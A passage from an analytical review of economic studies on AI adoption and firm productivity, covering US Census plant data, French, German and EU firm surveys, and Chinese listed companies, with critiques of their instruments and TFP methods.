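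Automation.com's *Report AI adoption US manufacturing quadrupled* does not account for the change in wording when it compares 2026 with 2023. If the new wording doubled the measured rate among manufacturers too, actual use only doubled. The same article puts 87% of manufacturers "on the sidelines", which leaves about 13% using AI in early 2026, compared with 23% of plants in 2021. This gap probably reflects differences between the surveys rather than factories giving up AI. The newer figure counts firms of every size, while the older one counts mostly larger plants and came from a survey that prompted managers with a list of uses.

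To relate AI to productivity, McElheran and colleagues turn the answers into an index. Each use counts as one if the plant relies on it for at least some of its work, and a technology that the plant is only testing counts as zero. They rescale the uses, add them up, and rescale the total so that one unit equals one standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation is large because most plants have no AI. For example, if 77% of plants had no uses of AI, 13% had two and 10% had six, one standard deviation would be about 1.8 uses, so a plant that went from none to two would move up by slightly more than one standard deviation.

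### A 10% advantage that disappears

In a simple comparison, McElheran and colleagues found that plants with one standard deviation more AI produced about 10% more value added, even after controlling for other analytics tools. They then added further controls, one group at a time.

| Controls, each added to those above | Difference in value added per standard deviation of AI |
| --- | --- |
| Other analytics tools | +10% |
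| Computer equipment and cloud spending | +8% |
| Number of employees, energy use, industry, belonging to a multi-plant firm | +0.6% |
| Education, management practices, type of production, unions, headquarters on site | −0.4% |
| Age of the plant | −0.3% |
| Capital stock | −1.3% |

Most of the advantage came from size and industry. Among plants in the same industry with similar numbers of workers, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. In the last row, plants with more AI have lower TFP because they used more machines and buildings to make about as much per worker as other plants.

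The published estimate is a loss of 1.33%, which is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 2.7% to roughly no effect. Because the estimate is measured in dollars of value added, it would include any difference in the prices that AI users charge. In the invented factory of the first section, where value added was 40% of output, it would correspond to a loss of about 0.5% in gross-output TFP.

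Economists usually expect better-performing businesses to be more likely to adopt a new technology, which makes its benefits look larger than they are. McElheran and colleagues found few signs of this. With the other controls in place, growth between 2019 and 2021 did not predict AI use, and plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 used slightly less AI, if anything. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that prior productivity does not predict use. But a plant that was ordinary in 2019 may still adopt AI because its managers correctly expect to gain from it, and no control variable captures that expectation.

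### Where the 44% comes from

McElheran and colleagues address this with an instrumental variable, something that shifts AI use but affects productivity only through AI use. A lottery for free AI would be ideal. Winners would use more AI than losers but would otherwise be the same on average, so any difference in productivity would come from the AI. Suppose winners turn out 2% more productive. If they used one unit more AI than losers, a unit of AI is worth 2%. If half of them left the prize in its box, so that winners used only half a unit more on average, a unit is worth 4%. In general:

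**Effect of AI = difference in productivity between the two groups ÷ difference in their AI use**

No one assigned AI to factories by lottery, so McElheran and colleagues use a survey question that asked managers what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 43% named cost, 28% named the lack of a use for it, and 12% named a lack of AI expertise. Their instrument for AI adoption is the absence of this last complaint. They assume that some plants happen to have people who know about AI, which makes adoption cheaper, and that this knowledge has little to do with how well those people run a factory. Most of the managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so firms are unlikely to have hired them for their AI skills.

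Plants that did not complain about expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. They also produced about 6% less value added than similar plants with the same number of workers. In the logarithms that the regression uses, the calculation for labour productivity is:

**−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77**

For TFP, which also takes capital into account, the result is −0.587 in logarithms. Raising *e* to that power and subtracting 1 gives a loss of 44%. In their April 2025 version, McElheran and colleagues described this result as a loss of around 60 percentage points, and MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats that figure. Reading a logarithm as a percentage is approximately correct only when the number is small.

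If a plant sells $100 million of goods and spends $60 million on materials, energy and services, a 44% loss of TFP would cut its value added from $40 million to $22.4 million. It would be making 18% less from the same inputs. McElheran and colleagues also estimate that one standard deviation more AI costs a plant about $11 million in profit, the entire profit of an average plant in the survey. They defend the size of the TFP estimate by pointing to a field experiment in Indian manufacturing, which implied that one standard deviation better management raised TFP by about 60%.

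The estimate that AI-using plants were 44% less productive than others comes from a calculation, not direct observation. The calculation starts from a TFP gap of about 5% between plants that did and did not complain about expertise, and multiplies it by 12 because the two groups differed so little in their use of AI. This also multiplies the uncertainty, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13% to one of 65%.

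### Which plants the estimate describes

Even a perfect instrument measures the effect of AI only at plants where the instrument changes the decision to adopt it. Some plants expect so much from AI that they would hire experts if they had none, and others have no use for it and would not adopt it however many experts they had. The estimate therefore leaves out both kinds and describes only marginal adopters, the plants that use AI if they have the expertise and otherwise don't.

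McElheran and colleagues estimate that these plants made up about 3% of the sample. Compared with the average plant, they were more likely to belong to a multi-plant firm and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but much less likely to have digitised most of their information or to share a site with headquarters. They had a reason to try AI, but they had less data to train it on and perhaps less support from senior management, which would make a poor start more likely. The researchers do not apply the 44% figure to digitally advanced plants.

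The 3% also provides a check on the estimate. If plants without the complaint have 5% lower TFP on average, and the whole gap comes from AI at 3% of plants, each of those plants must have lost about 80% of its value added for given inputs. Such a large loss is very hard to believe at factories that stayed open. Plants that would have used AI anyway may have used more of it because they had the expertise, which would spread the loss across more plants. Otherwise, part of the 5% gap has another cause.

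### How the instrument could fail

McElheran and colleagues mainly worry that AI expertise is correlated with general competence. Plants that don't complain of lacking AI expertise would then be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, and the true effect of AI would be even worse than the estimate. The researchers find that these plants are less productive and take this as evidence against the problem.

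A manager who reports lacking AI expertise has usually thought about using AI, while many of the other 88% may never have considered it or may have found no use for it. If managers who think about new technology also run better factories, the plants without the complaint would be less productive even if AI had no effect. If this difference in management accounts for 2 points of the 5% productivity gap, the estimated loss from AI falls from 44% to about 29%, and if it accounts for 4 points, the loss is about 10%.

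One of the paper's tests can detect such a difference. McElheran and colleagues found two kinds of plants where expertise has no effect on AI use. Job shops make small batches to order, so they rarely have enough repeated cases to train a model, and companies with only one plant often lack the scale. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, it should make no difference to productivity at these plants. The estimated differences were small, −2% at job shops and −1% at single-plant companies, and neither was statistically significant. But both margins of error were about 6 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample.

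They also tried a placebo instrument based on another answer to the same question, that AI was already widely used at the plant. Managers who gave this answer presumably expected a lot from AI. If such optimism were driving the main result, the placebo should produce a large effect too. The estimated effect was a labour productivity gain of about 7%, which was not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the question alone produced the loss, but the plants without the complaint could still have differed from the rest in other ways.

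The instrumental estimate is suspiciously far from the ordinary one, at more than 40 times its size on the logarithmic scale. McElheran and colleagues point out that errors in measuring AI use shrink ordinary estimates towards zero, and that an instrument corrects for this. But for such errors to explain the whole gap, only about 2% of the remaining variation in the AI index could be real, and the survey would hardly have measured AI at all. The rest of the gap has to come from the marginal adopters being very different from other plants, or from the instrument failing.

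The same regression also gives an estimated 24% gain in TFP from predictive analytics, while the ordinary comparison shows none. Plants with more predictive analytics tend to have more AI and perform about as well as other plants. A huge estimated loss from AI therefore has to be offset by a large estimated gain from predictive analytics, so doubts about the gain are also a reason to doubt the loss.

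### The same firms in 2012 and 2017

A different dataset gives a more believable number. McElheran and colleagues followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between the 2012 and 2017 economic censuses, and took each firm's AI use from a survey covering 2017. Its questions were only about technologies, so it matches the narrower definition of AI. The survey found that roughly 12% of manufacturers used AI in 2017, according to *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), an earlier paper by McElheran and others.

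The researchers assume that no firm used AI in 2012 and ask whether firms with more AI in 2017 had improved less since 2012 than other firms. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a good location. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.9% lower value added for given inputs and 2.6% lower sales. The 95% confidence interval for the loss in value added is 0.9% to 2.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

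Changes within a firm could still bias the estimate. A company that loses orders to a foreign rival may adopt AI to cut costs, and its slump would then look like an effect of AI. The assumption about 2012 also can't be strictly true, because some factories had machine vision long before then, and any dip they suffered came too early to appear in the data. Even so, this estimate doesn't need an instrument, and it is close to the 1.33% found with a different survey and method. Together, the two results seem to support a loss of 1% to 3% for the average user.

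Firms that put more weight on entering new markets and launching new products lost less, while firms that focused on low costs and low prices saw no such benefit. McElheran and colleagues suggest that expanding firms can spread the cost of AI over more output.

### Half-finished goods, robots and lost routines

A loss in the accounts could be an illusion if a plant spends money on training and redesign that will pay off later. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for signs of physical disruption. Using the same instrument, they estimate that one standard deviation more AI has these effects:

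- Work in progress rises by $2.9 million, when the average plant's rose by less than half a million.
- The number of industrial robots rises by about 50%.
- The number of employees falls by about 43%.

By Little's law, if work in progress rises while throughput stays the same, each item takes longer to get through the plant. Many American factories keep stocks low so that a fault at one station quickly shows up at the next. A pile of half-finished goods suggests that the stations on their lines were no longer working at matching rates. The extra robots suggest that the plants were rebuilding production lines as well as installing software.

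The pattern makes sense, but these results do not independently confirm the 44%, because all of them are calculated by dividing by the same 0.083. If plants that complain about AI expertise differ from others in some further way, every figure in the list is wrong for the same reason. Parts shortages in 2021 also left many factories with unfinished goods, and plants in large firms with long supply chains may have been affected more.

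The losses came almost entirely from plants more than 25 years old, where TFP fell by about two-thirds. At younger plants, the estimated effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant. The older plants' scores for structured management practices, such as tracking performance indicators and setting production targets, also fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. In particular, these plants did less to show the indicators to ordinary workers and to make sure that workers knew the targets.

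To explain why this could hurt, McElheran and colleagues cite Levitt, List and Syverson's study of an American car plant. Workers there wrote problems on whiteboards and managers collected them, so a fix one worker found became available to everyone at a similar station. An old factory has years of such knowledge in its routines. If managers replace the whiteboard with a prediction system and lay off the workers who used it, the plant loses that knowledge before the system can make up for it.

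The share of the loss that comes from abandoned practices depends on how it is calculated. The December version puts it at roughly half, because the 32% loss from worse management is about half of the 68% total. But percentage losses compound. A plant that loses 32% and then 53% of what remains has lost 68% in all, so the other causes would account for considerably more of the loss than management. On a logarithmic scale, where the losses can be added, management accounts for about a third, as in the April version.

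It is also uncertain whether plants abandoned these practices. The estimate uses the instrument to compare old plants with one another, and does not track whether a given plant stopped using whiteboards, for example. In the direct comparison, plants with more AI monitored production more closely but tied pay and promotion to performance less often.

### Gains at sister plants

AI also seems to have helped plants that did not adopt it. For each plant in a multi-plant firm, McElheran and colleagues measured how much AI the firm's other plants used. Their instrumental variable was the number of those other plants that did not complain about a lack of expertise. They estimate that non-adopting plants in AI-using firms had 40% higher labour productivity. They think this is because AI is cheap to copy, so what one plant learns about detecting faults can help the others.

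That could happen without any AI at the second plant if, for example, engineers find the cause of a defect at one site and correct it at all of them. But a firm might also move profitable orders from one plant to another while it installs AI at the first. The first plant's productivity would fall and the other's would rise, without anyone having learned anything. The 40% comes from the same kind of instrument as the 44%, so its size is just as doubtful.

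Spillovers of any size would distort a comparison between plants. Suppose a firm has two identical plants, each with a productivity of 100, and installs AI in one. That plant's productivity stays at 100, while the other's rises to 104 because of what the engineers learn. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that AI lowers productivity by about 4%, when the firm as a whole has gained 2%. The panel of firms avoids this mistake because it combines all of a firm's plants, and it still shows a loss.

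### Is it a J-curve?

McElheran and colleagues illustrate the J-curve with a production line whose AI learns by trying new settings. At first, many of the new settings work worse than the old ones and the line loses output, but the system learns from each trial and eventually finds settings that no one had tried.

The evidence for the rise comes from the panel of firms. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 grew faster than other firms over the four years to 2021, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in labour productivity. Total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% over the same period.

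The data don't show any individual plant declining and then recovering. The 1.33% and the 44% come from plants surveyed once, in 2021, while the later growth comes from firms that already used AI in 2017. The 1.9% loss comes from the same panel as the growth, but it measures value added for given inputs, whereas the growth figures track sales and sales per worker. The data also don't record when firms adopted AI. A firm that reported using it in 2017 might have installed it in 2013 or a month before the survey, so the data can't show whether the firm had a dip or when it ended.

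Firms that closed before 2021 are missing from the growth figures. Suppose ten firms adopt AI, and productivity rises 5% at five of them and falls 5% at the other five. The average effect is zero. If two of the firms with falling productivity close, the remaining eight show an average gain of 1.25%. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their long-term results are probably biased upward.

Even taken at face value, the 0.3% gain in labour productivity is less than a fifth of the 1.9% loss that came before it. The gain shows faster growth, but productivity at the average adopter remained well below the level it would have reached without the loss.

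The results by age raise a more basic doubt. McElheran and colleagues publish how the effect of AI changes with the age of the firm, and those coefficients imply the following effects of one standard deviation more AI:

| Age of firm | Value added for given inputs, 2012–2017 | Labour productivity growth, 2017–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
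| 50 years | −4.1% | 0.0% |

Productivity fell and then rose only at firms in the middle of the age range, and it rose by much less than it fell. The youngest firms had no dip, while the oldest had no recovery. McElheran and colleagues mention a productivity gain of roughly 2% for younger businesses, but by these coefficients a firm would have to be one year old to get it. A simpler account, that AI helped young firms and hurt old ones, fits the figures about as well as a J-curve does. Old firms may still recover if they need longer than four years, and later data could show whether they do.

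Those later years will also involve different AI. The plant survey asked about 2021, and the Bureau planned to collect it between May and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Firms now use AI mostly in the office. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on firms in all industries, 52% of AI-using firms used it in sales and marketing, more than in any other function, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts. Using a chatbot to draft sales letters doesn't require moving machines, as adding a vision system to a 40-year-old production line might, so the dip may be much shallower.

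## French and German firms: AI's effect or better firms adopting AI

French and German firms that used AI in 2018 were more productive than firms that did not, and two studies disagree about why. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, conclude that French firms that were already more productive were more likely to adopt AI. They make an exception for firms that developed their own AI. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, conclude that AI made German firms more productive.

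The French and German results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both countries, most of the productivity advantage of firms that use AI disappears in comparisons of similar firms, and the roughly 6% that remains in Germany is barely distinguishable from zero.

The French study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *AI Users Are Not All Alike*. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) cites that version for the same main finding.

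### Two surveys covering 2018

| | France | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | The statistical office's survey of information technology | The German part of the EU's Community Innovation Survey |
| Firms | About 9,000 with ten or more employees, in manufacturing and market services | 5,851 with five or more employees, in manufacturing, mining, utilities and business services |
| AI question | Did the firm use software or equipment that incorporates AI? | Which of four AI methods did it use, and in which of five areas? |
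| Financial data | Balance sheets | The survey itself |
| Main controls | Digital tools, skills, broadband, past productivity | Labour, capital, bought inputs, industry, age, research, software spending |

The French question relies on managers to recognise AI in what they have bought. The German question asks about specific methods, namely language understanding, image recognition, machine learning and knowledge-based systems. Knowledge-based systems can consist of rules written by hand, so the German definition is fairly broad. Even so, only 409 of the German firms (7%) used AI, and those firms reported an average of about 2.5 of the 20 possible combinations of method and area.

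### How the German gap shrinks

The average German firm that used AI sold €114 million of goods and services in 2018, compared with €34 million for the average firm that did not. Most of that difference is due to size, since users had 245 employees on average and non-users 84. The table shows how the gap changes as the comparison becomes fairer. The first two rows are based on averages published by Czarnitzki and colleagues, and the other three come from their regressions.

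| What the comparison holds equal | How much more AI users sell |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | +241% |
| Number of employees, by simple division | +18% |
| Labour, capital and bought inputs | +14.9% |
| Also age, continuous research, new equipment and industry | +6.2% |
| Also past software spending | +5.7% |

The third row compares TFP, measured on a gross-output basis with sales standing in for quantities. The advantage falls by more than half in the fourth row, where Czarnitzki and colleagues add industry, research and the other characteristics. They add these all at once, so the table doesn't show how much each one matters, but AI users and non-users clearly differ in both industry and research. Half of AI users did research continuously, against 19% of non-users. About 17% of users were in telecommunications, programming and information services, against 4% of non-users. Users spent 29%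 of their sales on materials, energy and services, against 45% for non-users, which suggests that the two groups were in quite different lines of business.

Controlling for software spending hardly changes the result, but the measure is too poor for this to be strong evidence against the idea that AI users are just more digital firms. Czarnitzki and colleagues know the previous year's software spending for only about half of the firms. For the rest, they enter a zero and a flag for the missing figure. They also warn that software spending may include the AI itself, in which case the control removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

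The 95% interval around the 5.7% estimate runs from about zero to 12%. With value added instead of sales as the measure of output, the estimate is 5.4% and not statistically significant. By the conversion in the first section, a gross-output gain of 5.7% should appear as a gain of about 8% in value added, because value added makes up 71% of AI users' sales. The margin of error covers both 5.4% and 8%, so the value-added result is consistent with the sales result but adds little support for it.

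Czarnitzki and colleagues also compare each firm with its own previous year. For the same growth in inputs, AI users' sales grew 1.2% faster between 2017 and 2018. The survey covered AI only once, so the researchers have to assume that users had invested in it recently. If a firm adopted AI in 2014, its growth in 2018 is weak evidence of the effect of adoption.

### Instruments that pick out innovative firms

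When Czarnitzki and colleagues use instrumental variables, the estimated coefficient rises to 1.23 in logarithms, which means that a firm with AI sells 3.4 times as much from the same inputs. This is as large as the gap in the first row of the table, which arose mostly because AI users had three times the staff. The researchers call the coefficients "somewhat high". Giving more weight to non-users that resemble AI users lowers the estimate to between 35% and 39%, which is still hard to believe because most AI users had only one AI method in one area.

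Their instruments are the number of firms in the same industry that had introduced AI, the firm's past spending on innovation per employee, and whether internal resistance had delayed its innovations. All three could affect sales other than through AI. Past innovation spending, for example, pays for better products. The researchers control for whether a firm does research continuously and whether it has acquired new technology, but these yes-or-no answers don't measure how much the firm spent or how well it spent the money.

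Czarnitzki and colleagues used resistance as an instrument because reluctant staff might keep a firm from adopting AI, but firms that reported resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. This is probably because only firms that try new things run into resistance to them. If so, the instrument picks out innovative firms and can't separate AI's effect from the tendency of better firms to adopt it. A standard test found no conflict between the three instruments, but they would also agree if they all picked out innovative firms, and the estimate would still be wrong.

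The 5.7% is therefore the better German estimate, and it is an association that selection may still inflate.

### What the French controls add

Calvino and Fontanelli have several controls that the German study lacks. They control for how many of three digital tools a firm uses (customer-management software, planning software and online sales), whether it employs computing specialists, whether it trains other staff in computing, and whether it has broadband of at least 100 megabits a second. Most importantly, they control for past productivity, so they compare an AI user with a non-user that was about as productive before.

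On average, French firms that used AI were more productive than those that didn't. This gap was driven mainly by large firms and appeared especially in information and communication technology. When digital tools, skills, infrastructure and past productivity are held equal, the link between AI use and productivity disappears for AI users as a group. Calvino and Fontanelli's *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, which covers 11 countries, also finds that such assets play a critical role in AI users' productivity advantage.

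Controlling for past productivity can hide AI's effect, though. Suppose a firm installs AI in 2015 and its productivity rises from 100 to 105 and stays there. A study of AI use in 2018 that controls for 2017 productivity will compare this firm with a non-user that was at 105 all along, and find no effect. The French survey asked whether firms used AI in 2018. Ruling out this error would require knowing when each firm started using it.

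Firms that developed their own AI were still more productive after all these controls. The advantage also remained in a model that jointly estimates the decision to adopt AI and its effect, to allow for unobserved traits that influence both. Calvino and Fontanelli attribute the advantage to AI, and suggest that firms that buy AI may need more time and investment before they benefit. They may be right, but a firm that could build AI in 2018 had scarce engineers who probably improved its other software too. Many of these firms were also technology firms, and AI may have been part of what they sold.

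The distinction between developing AI and buying it could reconcile the French and German results. The German survey asked whether firms had developed their AI in-house, but the published estimates combine developers and buyers. If, say, 40% of German users were developers and gained 14% while the buyers gained nothing, the average gain would be 5.6%, almost exactly what Czarnitzki and colleagues found.

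Another French study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, follows firms from 2017 to 2020. It finds that adopters were already larger and more productive before they adopted AI, and that their sales and employment rose afterward. The paper infers that AI raised productivity and so allowed firms to grow. However, if sales and employment rise by the same percentage, sales per worker do not change.

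### Robots and cloud computing

Some of what remains in the AI coefficient could belong to technologies that the researchers left out. The German regressions include neither cloud computing nor robots. Calvino and Fontanelli leave robots out of their count of digital tools because robots are common in factories and rare in consultancies, and so would be a poor general measure of how digital a firm is. That makes sense for the whole economy but is unfortunate for anyone interested in manufacturing. The size of the resulting error depends on two things:

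**Measured AI effect = true AI effect + (effect of robots × how much likelier AI users are to have them)**

If robots raise productivity by 10%, and AI users are 30 percentage points more likely to have them than otherwise similar firms, 3 percentage points of the AI coefficient are due to robots. That would be more than half of the German estimate. For cloud computing, the American plant survey offers a rough guide. Controlling for computer equipment and cloud spending lowered AI's apparent advantage there from 10% to 8%.

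Controlling for every other technology on the list can remove part of AI's own effect, because AI often needs those technologies. A model that predicts machine faults, for example, needs sensor data and somewhere to store and process them. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a study of Korean firms by Lee and others, which found larger gains from AI among firms that had invested in cloud computing and databases.

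Take 100 invented firms that use the same labour, machines and materials:

| Type of firm | Number of firms | Output of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither technology | 60 | 100 |
| Cloud only | 10 | 104 |
| AI only | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 20 | 114 |

AI adds 10 units at a firm that has the cloud and nothing at a firm that doesn't. Of the 30 firms with AI, 20 have the cloud, so the average AI user gains 6.7 units from AI.

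A researcher who compares all AI users with all non-users finds a gap of 8.8 units. That is too high, because AI users are also more likely to have the cloud, which adds 4 units by itself. If the researcher adds the usual control for cloud use, the AI coefficient falls to 4.4, which is too low. The regression estimates a single AI coefficient by averaging the effect of zero among firms without the cloud and the effect of 10 among firms with it. It puts 56% of the weight on firms without the cloud, although they make up only a third of AI users.

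The researcher can avoid this by estimating AI's effect separately for firms with and without the cloud, which gives the correct answers of 10 and zero. This requires data on enough firms with only one of the two technologies. If every firm had both technologies or neither, the researcher could estimate the joint gain of 14 but not how much each technology contributed.

Even with complete data, we can't determine how much of the 14 is due to AI, because the split depends on which technology comes first. If the cloud comes first, it adds 4 and AI adds 10, but if AI comes first, it adds nothing and the cloud adds all 14. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives AI 5 and the cloud 9, but this is a convention for sharing credit, and no firm actually gains those amounts. For a manager deciding what to adopt next, AI is worth 10 if the firm already has the cloud. If the firm has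 neither, the manager should compare 14 with the cost of both.

Published figures often don't separate AI's contribution from that of other changes made at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation* (Rammer, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2022) uses the same German survey to estimate that process innovations involving AI contributed about 6% of the annual cost savings of German business. If a firm redesigned a production line, bought new machines and used AI to control them, such a figure may include the whole saving.

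The order in which firms acquire technologies also affects which controls make sense. If a firm moves to the cloud in order to run AI, the move is part of the effect of adopting AI, and controlling for it removes that part from the estimate. The control is more reasonable if the firm moved to the cloud years earlier. Lo Turco and Sterlacchini (2026), in *Factors enhancing AI adoption by firms. Evidence from France*, followed firms that took part in two rounds of the French survey. Those that in 2018 had data security systems, trained their staff in computing or collected customer information through websites were more likely to start using AI in 2020. At least for these assets, investment tended to come before AI, which supports the French choice of controls.

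### European firms matched with American ones

A newer and larger study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), tries to get around selection by using data on both EU and US firms. The data come from the European Investment Bank's annual survey for 2019 to 2024, which covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. The study finds that AI raises labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, by 4%.

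The survey covers "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in a single question. Predictive analytics was nearly three times as common as AI in the American plant survey, so many of the European "AI adopters" may have used analytics but not AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI adopters sold about 18% more per employee than non-adopters of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. The gap falls to 2.8% when they also control for investment, profitability, debt and total assets. The headline 4% comes from their instrument. For each European firm, they find the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class, matching on investment per employee, innovation, the use of bonds or new shares for finance, and whether managers track performance with a formal monitoring system. If most of the five use AI, they count the European firm as an adopter, whether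 or not it uses AI itself.

The method uses American firms' decisions because the hidden strengths of a particular European firm can't affect them. But the European firm's own characteristics determine which American firms it is matched with. Suppose one of two German machine makers of the same size develops new products and monitors its performance closely, while the other does neither. The first is matched with American firms that do both, and in the American data firms with a monitoring system are 12 percentage points more likely to use AI. If the first machine maker then sells more per employee, the method attributes the difference to AI, although good management and new products could explain it equally well and the regression controls for neither.

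Even if the instrument is valid, the 4% estimate also isn't the effect of adopting AI. Aldasoro and colleagues put the American firms' AI status directly into the regression. To get the effect of adoption, they would have to divide the result by the difference in AI use, as in the lottery example of the previous section, and they don't. If European firms with AI-using matches were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI themselves, the implied effect of adoption would be 4% ÷ 0.2 = 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the 4% estimate runs from 0.4% to about 8%, so the estimate is significant at the 5% level, not at the 1% level shown in the paper's table. With value added per employee in place of sales, the estimate is 3.4%.

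Aldasoro and colleagues do not estimate TFP. They attribute the gain in labour productivity to capital deepening because they find no effect on employment. But employment could be unchanged whether capital or TFP rose, and they don't measure AI's effect on capital per worker. Suppose the hypothetical factory from the first section sells 4% more with the same staff and buys 4% more materials, energy and services. Its labour productivity rises by 4% either way, but its TFP rises by 1.6% if its capital is unchanged and not at all if its capital grows by about 11%. The regression does compare firms whose total assets were similar a year earlier, which makes capital deepening a less likely explanation, at least for assets that appear on a balance sheet.

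The study is more useful on complementarity, because it lets the effect of AI vary with other spending. The estimated effect rises by 2.4 percentage points for each additional 1% of total assets that a firm spends on software and data, and by 5.9 points for each additional 1% spent on training. At firms that spend nothing on software and data, the estimate is 3.0% and not statistically significant. This fits the invented example, in which AI helps only when a firm also has the right complement. It doesn't prove that the other spending makes AI more effective, since firms that train their staff heavily may also be better at choosing which AI to buy.

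Large firms gained about 8% and medium-sized ones 4%, while the estimates for firms with fewer than 50 employees were negative and not significant.

### What this means for manufacturing

Neither Czarnitzki and colleagues nor Aldasoro and colleagues estimate the effect for manufacturing alone. The German estimate of 5.7% comes from a sample with 409 AI users, of which about 154 were manufacturers. A separate estimate for so few manufacturers would have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way, so even a true effect of 6% would be indistinguishable from zero. The German result is therefore compatible with the small losses at American plants.

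Among the French firms, the link was more prominent in information and communication technology, which suggests it was weaker in factories. Among the European Investment Bank's firms, spending on machinery made no difference to the estimated effect of AI. This is a little surprising if industrial AI works mainly through new equipment, but the estimate combines factories with shops, builders and service firms.

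Selection is likely to remain a problem in studying industrial AI, even as other kinds of AI spread to nearly all firms. Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, with limited productivity gains so far. It finds that other AI is spreading more gradually and depends more on a firm's organisation and digital capabilities. A factory that uses machine vision is therefore still likely to differ from its competitors in many other ways. Chatbots are now so common that firms without one may be unusual.

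## Chinese listed companies and AI measured from documents

Many researchers measure AI at China's listed companies by counting AI patents, job advertisements for AI skills, or AI-related words in annual reports. They then compare the result with TFP estimated from the companies' accounts. They use company documents because new ones appear every year. The French and German surveys asked about AI use in 2018, so they can't show when a firm began to use it.

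Most of these papers report that AI raises TFP, sometimes by a lot. But their coefficients often support a much smaller gain than the papers claim, and in one case a loss. Many of the AI measures also include so much ordinary computing that even the smaller figures are weak evidence about AI.

### Estimating TFP from company accounts

Growth accounting weights each input by its share of cost. Researchers with data on thousands of firms usually estimate the weights instead, from how output and inputs vary together. In simplified form, with everything in logarithms:

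**Output = a × labour + b × capital + productivity**

TFP is what remains of output after subtracting the labour and capital terms. Estimating those terms is difficult because managers know more about their firm's productivity than the researcher does, and more productive firms hire more workers and buy more capital. Suppose the true labour coefficient *a* is 0.6, and one firm is 10% more productive than another with the same capital and so hires 20% more workers. Its output is then 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22% higher. A researcher who sees only 20% more workers and 22% more output would estimate *a* at 1.1 and conclude that the firms are about equally productive.

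The usual solution is to use an observable variable as a proxy for productivity. Olley and Pakes use investment. They assume that, of two firms with the same capital, the more productive one always invests more, so productivity can be inferred from investment and capital. Levinsohn and Petrin make the same assumption about purchases of materials and other intermediate inputs, which helps because many firms invest nothing in some years. Pedotti (2025), in *Total Factor Productivity and Its Determinants*, calls this assumption the invertibility condition.

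Both methods first estimate the labour coefficient by comparing firms with the same capital and the same investment or purchases, and so presumably the same productivity. They then estimate the capital coefficient by assuming that this year's productivity is what last year's would predict, plus a surprise. Firms chose their capital before the surprise, so the right coefficient is the one that leaves the surprises unrelated to capital. Wooldridge's method keeps these assumptions but estimates both coefficients at once. This avoids a weakness in the first step, which can't estimate the labour coefficient if the firms being compared also hire the same number of workers.

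AI can break these assumptions. Suppose two factories have the same machines and staff and ship the same output, but one installs AI inspection, scraps less and buys 5% less material. That factory has become more productive, but under Levinsohn and Petrin's assumption its smaller purchases indicate lower productivity. Its output is then wrongly attributed to labour or capital, which shifts the estimated coefficients for every firm. When investment is used as the proxy instead, the error can go the other way. A company that buys AI equipment because of a subsidy invests more at the same productivity, so it looks more productive than it is.

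The assumption about surprises also fails if companies buy machines a year before the AI that will run on them. The later productivity gain is then correlated with capital, so the capital coefficient picks up part of AI's effect. One remedy is to include AI use when predicting the next year's productivity. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, tested an estimator of this kind on synthetic data with a true capital coefficient of 0.30, and it gave 0.34. If AI users have 25% more capital than other firms with the same workforce, even this small error lowers their estimated relative TFP by about 1%, which is as large as some of the effects that researchers are looking for.

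The Chinese studies generally estimate TFP without accounting for AI's effect on productivity, then test for that effect in a second stage.

### An AI index that counts servers and websites

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studies more than 3,000 listed companies from 2016 to 2022. It examines whether AI raises productivity more in technical fields that inventors have already combined with AI, a quality called domain AI readiness.

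The readiness measure uses the codes that classify each Chinese patent by technical field. Fields outside AI are ranked by how often their codes appear on the same patent as an AI code. Each field scores from 0.1 for the bottom tenth to 1 for the top tenth, or 0 if its code never appears with an AI code. A company's readiness is the average score of its patents. In the paper's example, a company has one patent that scores 0.8, six that score 0.5 and three that score 0.6, so its readiness is 0.56.

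Their measure of a company's own AI capability has three parts:

- how often AI words appear in the management's discussion in the annual report
- the value of AI-related assets listed in the notes to the accounts
- the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills

The word lists are very broad. "AI" words in the management discussion include mobile payment, fintech and digital marketing, and "AI" assets include servers, computers, software, 5G and websites. Judging by the average logarithm, a typical company had about 200 million yuan of such assets, nearly 4% of its total assets. Yet apparently only 0.3% of the average company's job advertisements asked for AI skills, so most of the "AI" assets were presumably ordinary information technology.

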